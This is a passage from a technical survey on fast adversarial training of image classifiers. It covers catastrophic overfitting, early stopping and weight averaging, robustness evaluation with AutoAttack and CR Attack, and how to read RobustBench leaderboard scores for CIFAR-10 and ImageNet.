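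The 7.5% figure may make the loss look flatter than it is. Pan trained with strong label smoothing, which sets the target probability for the correct class below 1. By a rough calculation, this keeps the loss above about 1.4, while assigning equal probability to all ten classes gives 2.3. As a share of that range, the change is about twice as large.

Collapse has some warning signs, but they appear within a single epoch. In Pan's runs, the cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions, which are normally similar, fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches before robustness dropped. An epoch has about 383 batches, so a test at the end of each epoch can easily miss this fall. Statistics computed from per-epoch curves gave a warning in only 3 of 11 collapsed runs.

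### What early stopping costs

Early stopping reduces training compute only if the run ends at the chosen checkpoint. Training with PGD-AT for 200 epochs and then picking the checkpoint from epoch 101 still uses 200 epochs of compute.

The test attack also takes compute. Running PGD-10 on 1,000 held-out images after every epoch adds about 10% to the compute of FGSM-RS training. Wong and colleagues instead ran a 5-step PGD attack on one training minibatch per epoch, which adds less than 1%. Testing a minibatch every 20 batches, as in *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training*, would add about a quarter if the test uses ten steps.

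A check on a small number of images can detect a collapse but cannot reliably choose the best checkpoint. At 50% robust accuracy, the standard error is about 4.4 points on 128 images and 1.6 points on 1,000. Chance alone would make two random minibatches of 128 differ by at least ten points in the wrong direction in about one of every twenty tests.

The attack used to select a checkpoint must also be strong enough to detect collapse. After collapse, one of Pan's networks appeared to have 86% robust accuracy under PGD with three steps of size 2/255, although PGD-10 broke it. Even PGD-10 on held-out images can miss collapse. Another of Pan's collapsed runs scored 59.2% on held-out images under PGD-10 but 25.6% on the test images under 50-step PGD. The selected checkpoint therefore needs a separate test with a stronger attack.

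Early stopping lowered clean accuracy much more in plain FGSM training than in PGD-AT. For PGD-AT on CIFAR-10, Rice and colleagues' best checkpoint was only 0.5 points less accurate on clean images than the final network. Wong and colleagues' plain FGSM run lost about 14 points when they stopped it before its collapse. Their timings suggest that it stopped around epoch 19 of 30, when the cyclic learning rate was still well over half its maximum. The network therefore missed most of the low-rate phase, in which it would normally have gained accuracy. Early stopping preserves some robustness in a run that would otherwise collapse, but it does not produce the network that a full run without collapse would have.

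### Averaging the weights

Weight averaging keeps a moving average $\bar{w}$ of the weights during training and uses it as the final network. It takes almost no extra compute, though testing both the averaged and the unaveraged network doubles the number of validation attacks. It also helps multi-step training, and raised PGD-AT's AutoAttack accuracy by about six points in Pan and Yao's benchmark.

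With a decay of 0.9995, the weight average covers roughly the last 2,000 batches, or five epochs. The latest 100 batches contribute only 5% of it, so a sudden collapse hardly changes it at first. The averaged network can still collapse later. It did so in four of 11 collapsed CIFAR-10 runs from the benchmark, 6 to 24 epochs after the original collapse, and in all nine CIFAR-100 runs that Pan could check.

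Pan's theory predicts more benefit from averaging the weights than these results show. It treats the drift as random, with the squared displacement of the weights after $T$ steps proportional to $T$ and that of their average proportional to $1/T$. But the $1/T$ rate applies to the average of the individual steps. The squared displacement of a random walk's average position is about a third of that of its final position, so it also grows with $T$. Averaging should therefore delay the damage, as the benchmark runs suggest.

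Pan uses the delay to repair runs during training. When PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images drops more than 8 points below its best value so far, the program replaces the current weights with the average. In healthy runs the drop never exceeded 6.5 points, and in collapsing runs it was at least 9.6 points in the first bad epoch. The reset has to come quickly. From the same starting run, a threshold of 8 points gave 50.61% accuracy under AutoAttack, while a threshold of 10 triggered the reset one epoch later and gave 7.94%.

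The reset works only with a training method whose average stays robust. Pan applied it to a single-step method that penalises differences between the predictions for clean and attacked images. Without the reset, two of four runs collapsed. With it, none of four did, and their mean accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.45%. A run took 1.05 hours, compared with about two for PGD-AT. With plain FGSM training, the reset gave only 38.34%, because the average lost robustness.

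This evidence is promising but limited. A reset occurred in only one of the four runs. One seed that had collapsed with the reset disabled did not collapse with it enabled, even though no reset took place, so chance explains part of the difference. Pan notes that four runs without a collapse are compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%.

### Plotting robustness against cost

Each method has its own best training length, so a fair comparison needs to plot robust accuracy against compute. Three CIFAR-10 results from Rice and colleagues, all under 10-step PGD, show how much the choice of a single point on that curve matters.

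| Training run | Passes per image | Best checkpoint | Final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS, 50 epochs, cyclic schedule | 100 | – | 46.8% |
| FGSM-RS, 200 epochs, sharp cuts | 400 | 46.3% | 40.2% |
| PGD-10, 200 epochs, sharp cuts | 2,200 | 56.8% | 48.6% |

The final checkpoints of the first and last runs show PGD-10 gaining 1.8 points for 22 times the compute. With the best PGD-10 checkpoint, at about 1,100 passes, the gain is 10 points for 11 times the compute. The FGSM-RS runs also show that more compute can make a method worse, so giving every method the same large budget would be unfair to FGSM-RS.

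To draw the curve, a researcher should choose several budgets, in passes per image or GPU minutes, and do a complete run of each method at each budget, with the learning-rate schedule scaled to fit. Each point needs several seeds and should include the runs that collapsed. The compute total should include the validation attacks and any epochs after the chosen checkpoint.

Each point should also show robust accuracy for both the best checkpoint, chosen on held-out images, and the final one, which is what someone would get without monitoring training. A gap of a few percentage points between them usually means robust overfitting, which early stopping can mostly prevent. If the final robust accuracy is near zero, the method has collapsed, and the clean accuracy of the best checkpoint shows whether stopping early left a usable network.

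## Measuring robustness with AutoAttack

Most of the robust accuracies quoted so far come from PGD attacks, which only give an upper bound on true robust accuracy. The size of the overestimate varies between networks and tends to be larger after single-step training, which can make comparisons between training methods unreliable. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack to give a more reliable score without any settings to tune. Evaluating with AutoAttack changes the ranking of several methods.

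### How PGD overstates robustness

The simplest cause of overestimated robustness is stopping the attack too early. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, PGD-AT had 48.35% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 10 PGD steps, 46.74% under 20 and 46.31% under 50. The gains from extra steps shrink quickly, though. Croce and Hein found that PGD's loss levels off after a few iterations at most step sizes, so the number of steps is a poor indicator of an attack's strength.

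A badly chosen step size can make a network look more robust than it is. Croce and Hein attacked public networks with 100 PGD steps and five restarts, using step sizes of a tenth of the radius, a quarter of it and twice the radius. Robust accuracy at these step sizes was 44.45%, 45.60% and 48.83% for the free network of Shafahi and colleagues, and 46.10%, 45.93% and 47.45% for the fast network of Wong and colleagues. The smallest step gave the strongest attack on the free network, and the middle one did on the fast network. The largest step raised the free network's measured accuracy by more than four points over the smallest.

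The loss can also stop giving useful gradients. Let $z_i$ be the network's raw score (logit) for class $i$ and $p_i$ the probability it assigns to that class. The pixel gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss is

$$\nabla_x \ell = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i .$$

When $p_y$ is almost 1, every term of the gradient is almost zero, and the computer rounds the gradient to exactly zero. Its sign is then also zero, so PGD doesn't move. Multiplying all the logits by a large constant has this effect without changing any predictions. Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 network with 81.30% clean accuracy that kept 78.94% accuracy under PGD at every step size they tried, but only 40.22% under AutoAttack. Dividing its logits by a constant made PGD far more effective. Half precision, which Wong and colleagues used to speed up training, covers a narrower range of numbers than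 single precision and would make the rounding worse, so the final test should run in single precision.

The remaining cause is gradient masking. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann et al., 2024) defines it as a local gradient that does not usefully point toward the nearest adversarial examples. An attack that follows such a gradient fails even though damaging perturbations exist within the radius.

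### Why single-step training is especially exposed

In adversarial training, the weights affect both the prediction and the perturbation, because the attack uses the network's own gradients. The training loss can therefore fall because the network resists strong perturbations, or because the attack now produces weak ones. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, called the latter a degenerate minimum. At such a minimum

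$$\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta_{\text{FGSM}}), y\big) \ll \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta), y\big),$$

so the loss on the training examples is small and the worst-case loss is large. Against a single-step attack, it is enough for the loss surface to curve sharply next to each image. Against PGD, the gradients would have to mislead the attack at several points in a row, which is presumably much harder to learn by accident.

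Tramèr and colleagues measured gradient masking on ImageNet with a variant of FGSM that steps towards the least likely class. On an ordinary Inception v3 network, this step reached 19% of the loss that an iterative attack found. On the same architecture after single-step training, it reached 7%. The trained network's gradients were larger on average than the ordinary network's (0.17 against 0.10), so they described the loss around the images badly, rather than the loss being flat there. The trained network also misclassified 26.6% of images perturbed with its own gradients but 36.3% of images perturbed with the gradients of a separate, undefended network. An attacker with full access should do better than one without it, so this result is a sign of masking.

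The masking develops during training. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) found that FGSM and PGD raised the loss by similar amounts early in FGSM training, but a large gap opened later. With PGD training, the gap stayed small throughout. This is the same process as catastrophic overfitting, measured here by how much each attack raises the loss.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner proposed a set of checks for gradient masking in 2018, and *Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training* (2021) reports all five for one CIFAR-10 defence:

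- Multi-step attacks should beat single-step ones. Accuracy was 76.81% under one PGD step and 44.83% under 40.
- Attacks on the network itself should beat attacks made on another network, which left 70.13%.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation should always succeed. It reduced accuracy to 0%.
- Random search should not find adversarial examples where PGD failed. It found none in 100,000 random points per image.
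- A larger radius should make the attack more successful. Accuracy fell from 44.83% at 8/255 to 8.12% at 64/255.

The defence passed every check, but its AutoAttack score was 39.43%, more than five points below its score under 40-step PGD. The checks can detect useless gradients, but passing them does not show that a PGD score is accurate.

### AutoAttack's four attacks

AutoAttack runs four attacks with the same settings on every network. Two of them are versions of Auto-PGD (APGD), which sets its step size automatically.

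**APGD on cross-entropy.** For 100 iterations, APGD takes gradient-sign steps and adds momentum, so that each update keeps a quarter of the previous movement:

$$z^{(k+1)} = P\big(x^{(k)} + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \ell)\big), \qquad x^{(k+1)} = P\big(x^{(k)} + 0.75\,(z^{(k+1)} - x^{(k)}) + 0.25\,(x^{(k)} - x^{(k-1)})\big).$$

Here $P$ clips the image back into the attack radius and the valid pixel range, and $z^{(k+1)}$ is an intermediate image, not a logit. The step size $\eta$ starts at twice the radius, which is 16/255 at the usual CIFAR-10 setting. APGD reviews it at checkpoints that depend only on the number of iterations. With 100 iterations, Croce and Hein's formula puts them at 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The step size halves at a checkpoint if either of these conditions holds:

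1. The loss rose in fewer than 75% of the steps since the previous checkpoint.
2. The step size did not change at the previous checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since then.

Each time APGD halves the step size, it restarts from the point with the highest loss so far. The long first period with large steps explores the region inside the radius, and the later, shorter periods refine the best point. With cross-entropy, APGD beat the best of six fixed-step versions of PGD on 32 of 43 networks. Most of the exceptions showed signs of gradient masking, and very large steps worked best on them because such steps amount to a kind of random search.

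**APGD on the difference-of-logits-ratio loss.** To avoid vanishing gradients, Croce and Hein replaced cross-entropy with

$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{\max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th largest logit. The numerator is the lead of the strongest wrong class over the correct one, so the loss is positive only when the network is wrong. Multiplying every logit by ten multiplies the numerator and the denominator by ten, and the loss stays the same. AutoAttack uses a targeted version, which pushes the image towards a chosen wrong class $t$:

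$$\frac{z_t - z_y}{z_{(1)} - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(z_{(3)} + z_{(4)}\big)}.$$

Targeted APGD makes one run of 100 iterations for each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes, which on CIFAR-10 means all of them. Trying many targets matters more here than using the ratio loss. On the fast network of Wong and colleagues, untargeted APGD left 45.60% accuracy with cross-entropy and 46.64% with the ratio loss, while the targeted version left 43.22%.

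**FAB.** The fast adaptive boundary attack looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction, rather than the one with the highest loss within a fixed radius. It linearly approximates the boundary between the correct class and a target class, again for nine targets. It uses gradients of the logits, but Croce and Hein report that it also seems to work on some networks with masked gradients.

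**Square Attack** uses no gradients, so gradient masking doesn't affect it. It changes square patches of the image at random, checks the network's output and keeps the changes that help the attack, for up to 5,000 queries per image.

AutoAttack then scores each image by its worst result. For $n$ test images and the set $A$ of four attacks, robust accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{a \in A} \mathbb{1}\big[f_\theta(x_i + \delta_i^{a}) \text{ predicts } y_i\big].$$

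An image counts as robust only if the network classifies it correctly under all four attacks, so the combined score can never be higher than the lowest individual one. Results for a network with a discontinuous activation function show why using different attacks helps. Its accuracy stayed at the clean value of 79.28% under FAB, but fell to 39.99% and 32.34% under the two versions of APGD and to 20.44% under Square Attack. The combined accuracy was 18.50%, whereas the original paper had reported 52.4%.

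Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic networks from published defences. Robust accuracy was lower than originally reported for all but one network, and more than ten percentage points lower for 13.

### The free, fast and YOPO networks under AutoAttack

Their test included the networks behind the original speed claims. All the networks in the table were trained on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Training method | Network | Clean accuracy | Reported robust accuracy | AutoAttack | Gap in points |
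|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOPO | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.20% | 47.98% | 44.83% | 3.15 |
| PGD-7, Mądry and colleagues | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.14% | 47.04% | 44.04% | 3.00 |
| Fast (FGSM-RS) | ResNet-18 | 83.34% | 46.06% | 43.21% | 2.85 |
| Free | WideResNet-34-10 | 86.11% | 46.19% | 41.47% | 4.72 |
| PGD-AT with early stopping, Rice and colleagues | WideResNet-34-20 | 85.34% | 58% | 53.42% | 4.58 |

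Free training lost the most under AutoAttack. Shafahi and colleagues reported that it beat PGD-7 by 0.8 points under 20-step PGD with ten restarts, but under AutoAttack the free network was 2.6 points behind. The claim that free training matches PGD-7 on CIFAR-10 therefore depended on the attack. Each row is a single network, so some of the difference could be chance, but it is far larger than the ±0.19 spread that Shafahi and colleagues measured under PGD.

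The fast network did better, staying within a point of the old PGD-7 network despite being much smaller. The early-stopped PGD-AT network scored ten points higher than the fast network under AutoAttack, but it is also much larger, so the gap combines the effects of training method and architecture.

The PGD results had supported fast training most strongly on MNIST. Under AutoAttack, however, the fast network's score there fell from 88.77% to 82.93%, almost entirely because of Square Attack, while the score of the PGD network of Mądry and colleagues fell only from 89.62% to 88.50%.

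A gap between a reported score and an AutoAttack score can come partly from evaluating different checkpoints. For the CIFAR-100 network of Rice and colleagues, Croce and Hein list a drop from 28.1% to 18.95%. The 28.1% was the accuracy of the best checkpoint. APGD on cross-entropy alone reduced accuracy to 20.57%, close to the 21.4% that Rice and colleagues reported for the end of training. The public network that Croce and Hein tested was probably the final checkpoint, in which case robust overfitting explains most of the nine-point gap.

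### SSAT: a ranking that reverses

*Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training* (Kim, Lee and Lee, 2021) blamed catastrophic overfitting on training only with perturbations of the maximum size. A network can then resist the full FGSM step but fail at a smaller step in the same direction, which Kim, Lee and Lee call decision boundary distortion. Their remedy, SSAT, searches for a suitable step size for each training image. Pan and Yao included SSAT in the FastAT Benchmark, which trains every method with the same recipe, and tested the networks with several attacks. The CIFAR-10 figures are averages over three seeds.

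| Method | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 | PGD-50 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSAT | 84.80% | 52.40% | 51.46% | 38.33% |
| PGD-AT | 85.35% | 48.35% | 46.31% | 44.33% |

SSAT leads PGD-AT by 5.2 points under PGD-50 but trails it by 6.0 points under AutoAttack. Chance cannot explain the reversal, since the largest standard deviation among these robust scores is 1.55 points. SSAT took less than a third of PGD-AT's training time, so a paper that reported only PGD-50 could have presented it as faster and more robust.

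Adding more PGD steps would not have exposed the problem. Going from 10 steps to 50 lowered SSAT's score by 0.9 points and PGD-AT's by 2.0, so SSAT's score looked more stable. The problem seems to be the loss that PGD maximises. CR Attack, which is described below and uses only gradients, gave SSAT a score of 38.32%, almost the same as AutoAttack did, so SSAT's gradients must lead to adversarial examples when the attack targets specific wrong classes. Croce and Hein saw the same pattern in several older defences, one of which scored 64.42% under APGD with cross-entropy and 37.29% with the targeted ratio loss.

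SSAT is the extreme case of a more general bias. PGD-50 scores were 4 to 6.5 points higher than AutoAttack scores for free training and the other single-step methods, excluding the unstable ELLE. The difference was 2.0 points for PGD-AT, and 3.7 with weight averaging. A comparison based on PGD-50 therefore favors single-step methods over multi-step training, often by a point or more.

### What AutoAttack can miss

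Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test rather than a final one. Its attacks are fixed, so a defence can defeat all four, intentionally or not. An adaptive attack, designed for that defence, may then reduce its robust accuracy much further.

A recent example is Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues' evaluation of the "ensemble everything everywhere" defence, which adds noise to copies of the image at several resolutions and combines predictions from several layers of the network. On CIFAR-10 it had 61.8% accuracy under AutoAttack. Plain PGD with 500 steps lowered that to 54.0%. Making the perturbations on a copy of the network that averaged the predictions, instead of using the defence's own method of combining them, lowered it to 32.6%. Averaging gradients over the random noise gave 27.5%, and further steps and a different loss gave 11.3%. The team tested only 100 images, but a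 fall of 50 points is far beyond sampling error. An earlier version of their attack had a bug that produced perturbations larger than the allowed radius, so adaptive attacks need checking too.

That defence used no adversarial training, and Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues note that many defences have been broken over the years, with those based on adversarial training the notable exception. AutoAttack results are therefore more trustworthy for PGD-AT than for an arbitrary defence. For a new single-step method, their trustworthiness is somewhere in between, because single-step training can unintentionally mask gradients.

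Another weakness is that AutoAttack tests only one radius. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) still calls AutoAttack the de facto standard, but argues that a failed attack at one radius can look like real robustness, so it measures accuracy over a range of radii. Some papers also run only part of AutoAttack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left out FAB and cut the gradient attacks from 100 steps to 40 to save compute, and its scores were about half a point above the official ones. This matters little when every method gets the same shortened test, but these scores should not be compared with full AutoAttack scores from other papers.

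### CR Attack as a cheaper check

AutoAttack takes a lot of compute, mostly because robust images have to go through all four attacks. Pan, Wu and colleagues (2025) report in *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* that AutoAttack took 114.6 and 177.0 hours on one Tesla V100 GPU to evaluate the top two CIFAR-10 networks on RobustBench. For a CIFAR-100 network with 42.67% robust accuracy, it made an average of 3,351 forward and 844 backward passes per image. On 10,000 test images that is 8.4 million backward passes, more than five times as many as in Wong and colleagues' 15-epoch FGSM-RS run.

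Their alternative, Constraint Relaxation (CR) Attack, temporarily lets the perturbation exceed the attack radius. It first runs PGD, then targets the wrong classes with the highest predicted probability. For each target, it takes up to 150 gradient-sign steps and halves the step size $\alpha$ every 30 steps. During the first ten steps of each 30, the perturbation may grow to $\varepsilon + \alpha$. At one later step, the attack shrinks it to $\varepsilon - \alpha$ as a partial restart. After every step, the attack clips a copy of the image to the true radius and stops if the network misclassifies it. The attack uses five restarts, and each one after the first is run only on images where the previous attempt came close to succeeding.

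On 105 robust networks from RobustBench, CR Attack made on average 38.3 times fewer forward passes and 15.9 times fewer backward passes than AutoAttack, and found a lower robust accuracy on 95 of them. The differences were small, typically 0.1 or 0.2 points. Pan and colleagues examined two networks image by image. CR Attack broke 18 test images that AutoAttack had missed on the first and 15 on the second, and missed none that AutoAttack had broken on the first and five on the second. Removing the radius relaxation raised the scores by only 0.1 to 0.3 points, so most of CR Attack's efficiency probably comes from its targeted loss, early stopping and restarts limited to near misses.

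Networks from fast training are a harder test of whether CR Attack agrees with AutoAttack, because RobustBench networks have already held up against AutoAttack. In the FastAT Benchmark, which shares authors with CR Attack, the CR Attack and AutoAttack scores on CIFAR-10 differed by at most 0.17 points for every method except ELLE. ELLE averaged 47.19% under PGD-50, 39.77% under CR Attack and 32.46% under AutoAttack, with large standard deviations. These averages are consistent with two sound runs, both at about 47% under CR Attack and AutoAttack, and one failed run at about 37% under PGD-50, 25% under CR Attack and 3% under AutoAttack.

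A test of single-step training has to detect networks like the one from that failed run. CR Attack relies entirely on gradients and has no gradient-free component like Square Attack for cases where gradients are misleading. It takes little enough compute to run on every seed and many checkpoints during development, where it is a better guide than PGD-10. The published score should still come from the full AutoAttack, run on the final network of every seed.

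## Reading RobustBench scores of cheaply trained models

RobustBench lists AutoAttack scores for about a hundred defences, including the original free, fast and YOPO networks, and researchers still compare their results against it. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports that the competitive models on RobustBench rely on adversarial training, and that those also trained on images from a diffusion model (a type of image generator) do especially well. Fast-trained networks rank near the bottom of the CIFAR-10 list, about 30 points behind the leader, but most of that gap comes from factors other than the number of attack steps.

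### Which networks qualify and what each row records

Croce and colleagues admit a classifier to RobustBench only if its gradient with respect to the input is generally non-zero, its predictions involve no randomness, and it makes predictions without an optimisation loop. Defences that break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without adding much robustness. Each entry also needs a public paper, and its authors normally have to share the trained network with the RobustBench team, who run AutoAttack themselves.

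None of these rules concerns training. Free, fast and multi-step training all produce ordinary deterministic classifiers, so their networks qualify on the same terms.

Each RobustBench row gives the paper and its venue, the clean accuracy, the AutoAttack accuracy, the lowest robust accuracy that any attack has reached, the architecture, and whether the network trained on extra data. The file behind each row, which Croce and colleagues document with their software, adds the attack radius and the robust accuracy from the original paper. The file has no field for training time, GPU, epochs or attack steps. It does have a count of forward passes, but this must be the number needed for a prediction, because the value for Rice and colleagues' network is 1.

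The only hint about training compute is a note, "Focuses on fast adversarial training", under the titles of YOPO, GradAlign and FGSM-RS. The note is missing from free training and from *Efficient Robust Training via Backward Smoothing*, which, judging by its title, also aims to save compute. The Backward Smoothing entry has 51.12% robust accuracy on a WideResNet-34-10, six points more than YOPO on the same network, so a reader who relies on the notes would underestimate what the compute-saving methods on the list have achieved.

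The attack adds little noise to the scores. When Croce and colleagues ran AutoAttack with four random seeds on each of four networks, the standard deviation was never above 0.02 points. But each row describes a single trained network, so readers cannot tell from the list how often a method such as FGSM-RS collapses when the training seed changes.

One column flags scores that may be too high. AutoAttack raises the flag when Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient attacks, which is a sign of gradient masking. The entry is "Unknown" for YOPO, GradAlign, FGSM-RS and free training, which is unfortunate because masking is most likely in single-step training.

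### The standings

The CIFAR-10 list has two versions. The website had 99 rows in April 2026. The Model Zoo, a collection of networks from the leaderboard that anyone can download, had 76 in May. Both include one undefended network at the bottom.

| Training method | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Website rank | Model Zoo rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top entry (Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024) | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 1 | 1 |
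| YOPO | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.20% | 44.83% | 78 | 72 |
| PGD-7, Mądry and colleagues | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.14% | 44.04% | 79 | – |
| FGSM with GradAlign | PreAct ResNet-18 | 79.84% | 43.93% | 80 | 73 |
| FGSM-RS | PreAct ResNet-18 | 83.34% | 43.21% | 82 | 74 |
| Free training | WideResNet-34-10 | 86.11% | 41.47% | 83 | – |

The Model Zoo leaves out both the free network and the multi-step PGD-7 network that early speed claims used as a baseline. Its list shows YOPO, GradAlign and FGSM-RS together at the bottom, but not that the PGD-7 network would rank among them.

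The ranking also does not account for clean accuracy. GradAlign ranks above FGSM-RS because its robust accuracy is 0.7 points higher, although its accuracy on unmodified images is 3.5 points lower.

A method's rank can change even when its score doesn't. A copy of the website's table from around 2024, which security researcher Nicholas Carlini used as a test question for language models, lists FGSM-RS 78th of 95 and free training 79th, with the same scores as now. The table has since gained four entries, all ranked above these two.

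The list seems to have stopped growing. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected every robust model on the leaderboard, including 98 for CIFAR-10 at this radius, published between 2018 and 2024. This matches the website, which has 99 rows including one for the undefended network. *VanillaBench* ranks a different model first, the 2024 network MeanSparse with 75.28%, because it uses the AutoAttack column. The website ranks by the lowest accuracy that any attack has reached, and an attack adapted to MeanSparse lowered its score to 73.10%.

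### Comparing rows that share a network or data

FGSM-RS is 30.5 points behind the top entry. The two networks differ in architecture, training images, schedule and training attack, so the gap cannot be attributed to any one of these. Some pairs of entries differ in fewer respects.

Training images are the easiest difference to overlook, because the extra-data column marks only real images from outside the dataset, not generated ones. The top entry is therefore listed without extra data, and its 300 million synthetic images, 6,000 times as many as the CIFAR-10 training set contains, appear only in a note under its title. According to the column and the notes, the best network trained only on the 50,000 original images ranks 38th, with 58.09%. FGSM-RS is 14.9 points behind it.

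The network also affects the score, but a small network can score much higher than 43%. Four rows besides those of FGSM-RS and GradAlign use the same PreAct ResNet-18. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) reached 58.50% with this network and 100 million generated images. The other three reached 57.67% with extra real images, and 57.09% and 56.66% with a million generated ones.

All four of those networks trained on additional images, so they don't isolate the effect of the training attack either. The closest entries without additional images are two ResNet-18 networks with 52.48% and 51.06%, eight or nine points above FGSM-RS. Both use newer methods with their own augmentation and schedules. A test of fast training needs a PreAct ResNet-18 baseline trained with plain PGD-AT on the original images, and the CIFAR-10 list doesn't include one.

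The table below compares pairs of rows that share the network, the added data, or both. All scores are robust accuracies from the website.

| What differs | What the rows share | Lower score | Higher score | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreAct ResNet-18 or WideResNet-70-16 | 100 million generated images, same paper | 58.50% | 66.10% | 7.6 |
| Original images only, or extra real images | WideResNet-70-16, same paper | 57.14% | 65.87% | 8.7 |
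| 100 million generated images (2021) or 20 million (2023) | WideResNet-28-10 | 63.38% | 67.31% | 3.9 |
| PGD-7 from Mądry and colleagues, or the best later method | WideResNet-34-10, original images only | 44.04% | 58.04% | 14.0 |

The last pair has the widest gap, although both rows use the same network and data. The gap reflects everything researchers changed after 2017, including schedules, losses, augmentation and weight averaging. "Multi-step training" can therefore mean a score of 44% or one more than ten points higher on the same network. Whether a method that uses less compute matches it depends on which row is the baseline.

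In the third pair, the 2023 network did better with a fifth as many images. It comes from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), which used a newer image generator, and image quality seems to matter more than the number of images. But the two papers probably also used different schedules, so this pair is weaker evidence than the first two.

*Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (2021) better isolates the effect of the data. On a ResNet-18, adding generated images raised robust accuracy to 55.7%, compared with 48.7% for TRADES. Half of every minibatch was generated, so training took twice as long as the baseline regardless of how many images the generator supplied. The ResNet-18 has 11.2 million weights and scored higher than Rice and colleagues' early-stopped PGD-AT network, which has 184.5 million and scored 53.4%. Fast training could presumably use generated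 images too, but none of the rows labelled as fast use them.

The effects of training data and schedule length are hard to separate completely. A common explanation of robust overfitting is that the training set is too small. If so, extra images make long runs useful. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* tests this by training a WideResNet-28-10 on generated images for different numbers of epochs and comparing the best and final checkpoints. A short schedule suits FGSM-RS on 50,000 images, where long runs lead to collapse, but it would leave little time to learn from millions more images. RobustBench records neither the number of epochs nor which checkpoint was submitted.

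### The compute behind the top entries

RobustBench does not list the training compute of the top entry, but its notes allow a rough lower estimate. FGSM-RS makes 60 passes per image in a 30-epoch run, or 3 million image passes on CIFAR-10. Going through the top entry's 300 million generated images once takes 100 times as many passes, before counting any attack steps.

Each of those passes also takes much more compute. A WideResNet's name gives its depth and width multiplier, and the compute per image grows roughly with the depth times the square of the width. By that rule, a WideResNet-94-16 needs about 8.6 times as much compute as a WideResNet-28-10, which needs several times as much as a PreAct ResNet-18. If the top run used every generated image once, it took well over 1,000 times as much compute as the fast run, even without counting the attack. Each PGD step would add about as much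 again, and generating the images takes further compute.

By the same rule, compute rises quickly near the top of the leaderboard. Bartoldson and colleagues also have a WideResNet-82-8 in third place, with 71.59%. Their leading network is 2.1 points more robust but takes about 4.6 times as much compute per image. The WideResNet-82-8 is 0.9 points more robust than the WideResNet-70-16 from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* and needs only about 30% as much compute per image. However, it trained on six times as many generated images, so its total training compute may not have been lower.

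A top RobustBench rank reflects a large amount of compute as well as a good method. FGSM-RS and the top entry serve such different needs that the gap between their scores is of little use to someone who has one GPU for an afternoon.

### ImageNet

The ImageNet list had 30 rows in May 2026, including an undefended ResNet-50. The top network, a large vision transformer, has 59.68% robust accuracy at a radius of 4/255. The FGSM-RS network of Wong and colleagues ranks 28th. Three of the defended networks are ResNet-50s, so they can be compared on the same architecture.

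| ResNet-50 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 55.62% | 26.24% |
| Engstrom and colleagues, 2019 | 62.56% | 29.22% |
| Salman and colleagues, 2020 | 64.02% | 34.96% |
| Undefended | 76.52% | 0.00% |

Croce and colleagues score ImageNet networks on a fixed random sample of 5,000 validation images. The standard error is about 0.6 points for a score of 26%, which is too small to explain the order of the three. Each network may use its own image resolution and cropping, so rows with the same architecture can still differ in their inputs.

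FGSM-RS trails the other two networks by 3.0 and 8.7 points. The list does not give the number of attack steps for either network, so the gaps cannot be converted into accuracy per gradient pass. The two networks differ by 5.7 points, almost twice the gap between FGSM-RS and the weaker one. Attack steps, epochs or the schedule could each explain this difference.

AutoAttack lowers the FGSM-RS score more on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. Wong and colleagues reported 30.18% on ImageNet under PGD-50-10 at this radius, about four points higher than the leaderboard score. Free training scored 31.08% in the same test, but the leaderboard includes no free-trained ImageNet network, so it cannot show whether free training would keep that small lead under AutoAttack.

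The more striking weakness of FGSM-RS is its low clean accuracy. Bunzel compared each robust network's clean accuracy with that of an ordinary network of the same or a similar architecture. On ImageNet, the average loss was 8.5 points and the largest was 20.51. The largest is almost certainly that of FGSM-RS, because its clean accuracy of 55.62% is exactly 20.51 points below the 76.13% usually quoted for the ordinary ResNet-50 in his reference collection.

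His count of 30 robust ImageNet networks appears to include the undefended one. The average clean accuracy he reports, 73.12%, matches the average of all 30 rows of the Model Zoo, and without the undefended network it would be 73.01%. Including that network barely changes the averages, but it probably explains the one "robust" ImageNet network that he found to be more accurate than its ordinary counterpart.

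*Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* reports 71.54% on ImageNet under AutoAttack for a network outside the list. This is nearly 12 points above the best listed network if both scores use the same perturbation radius.

### Whether generated images inflate the scores

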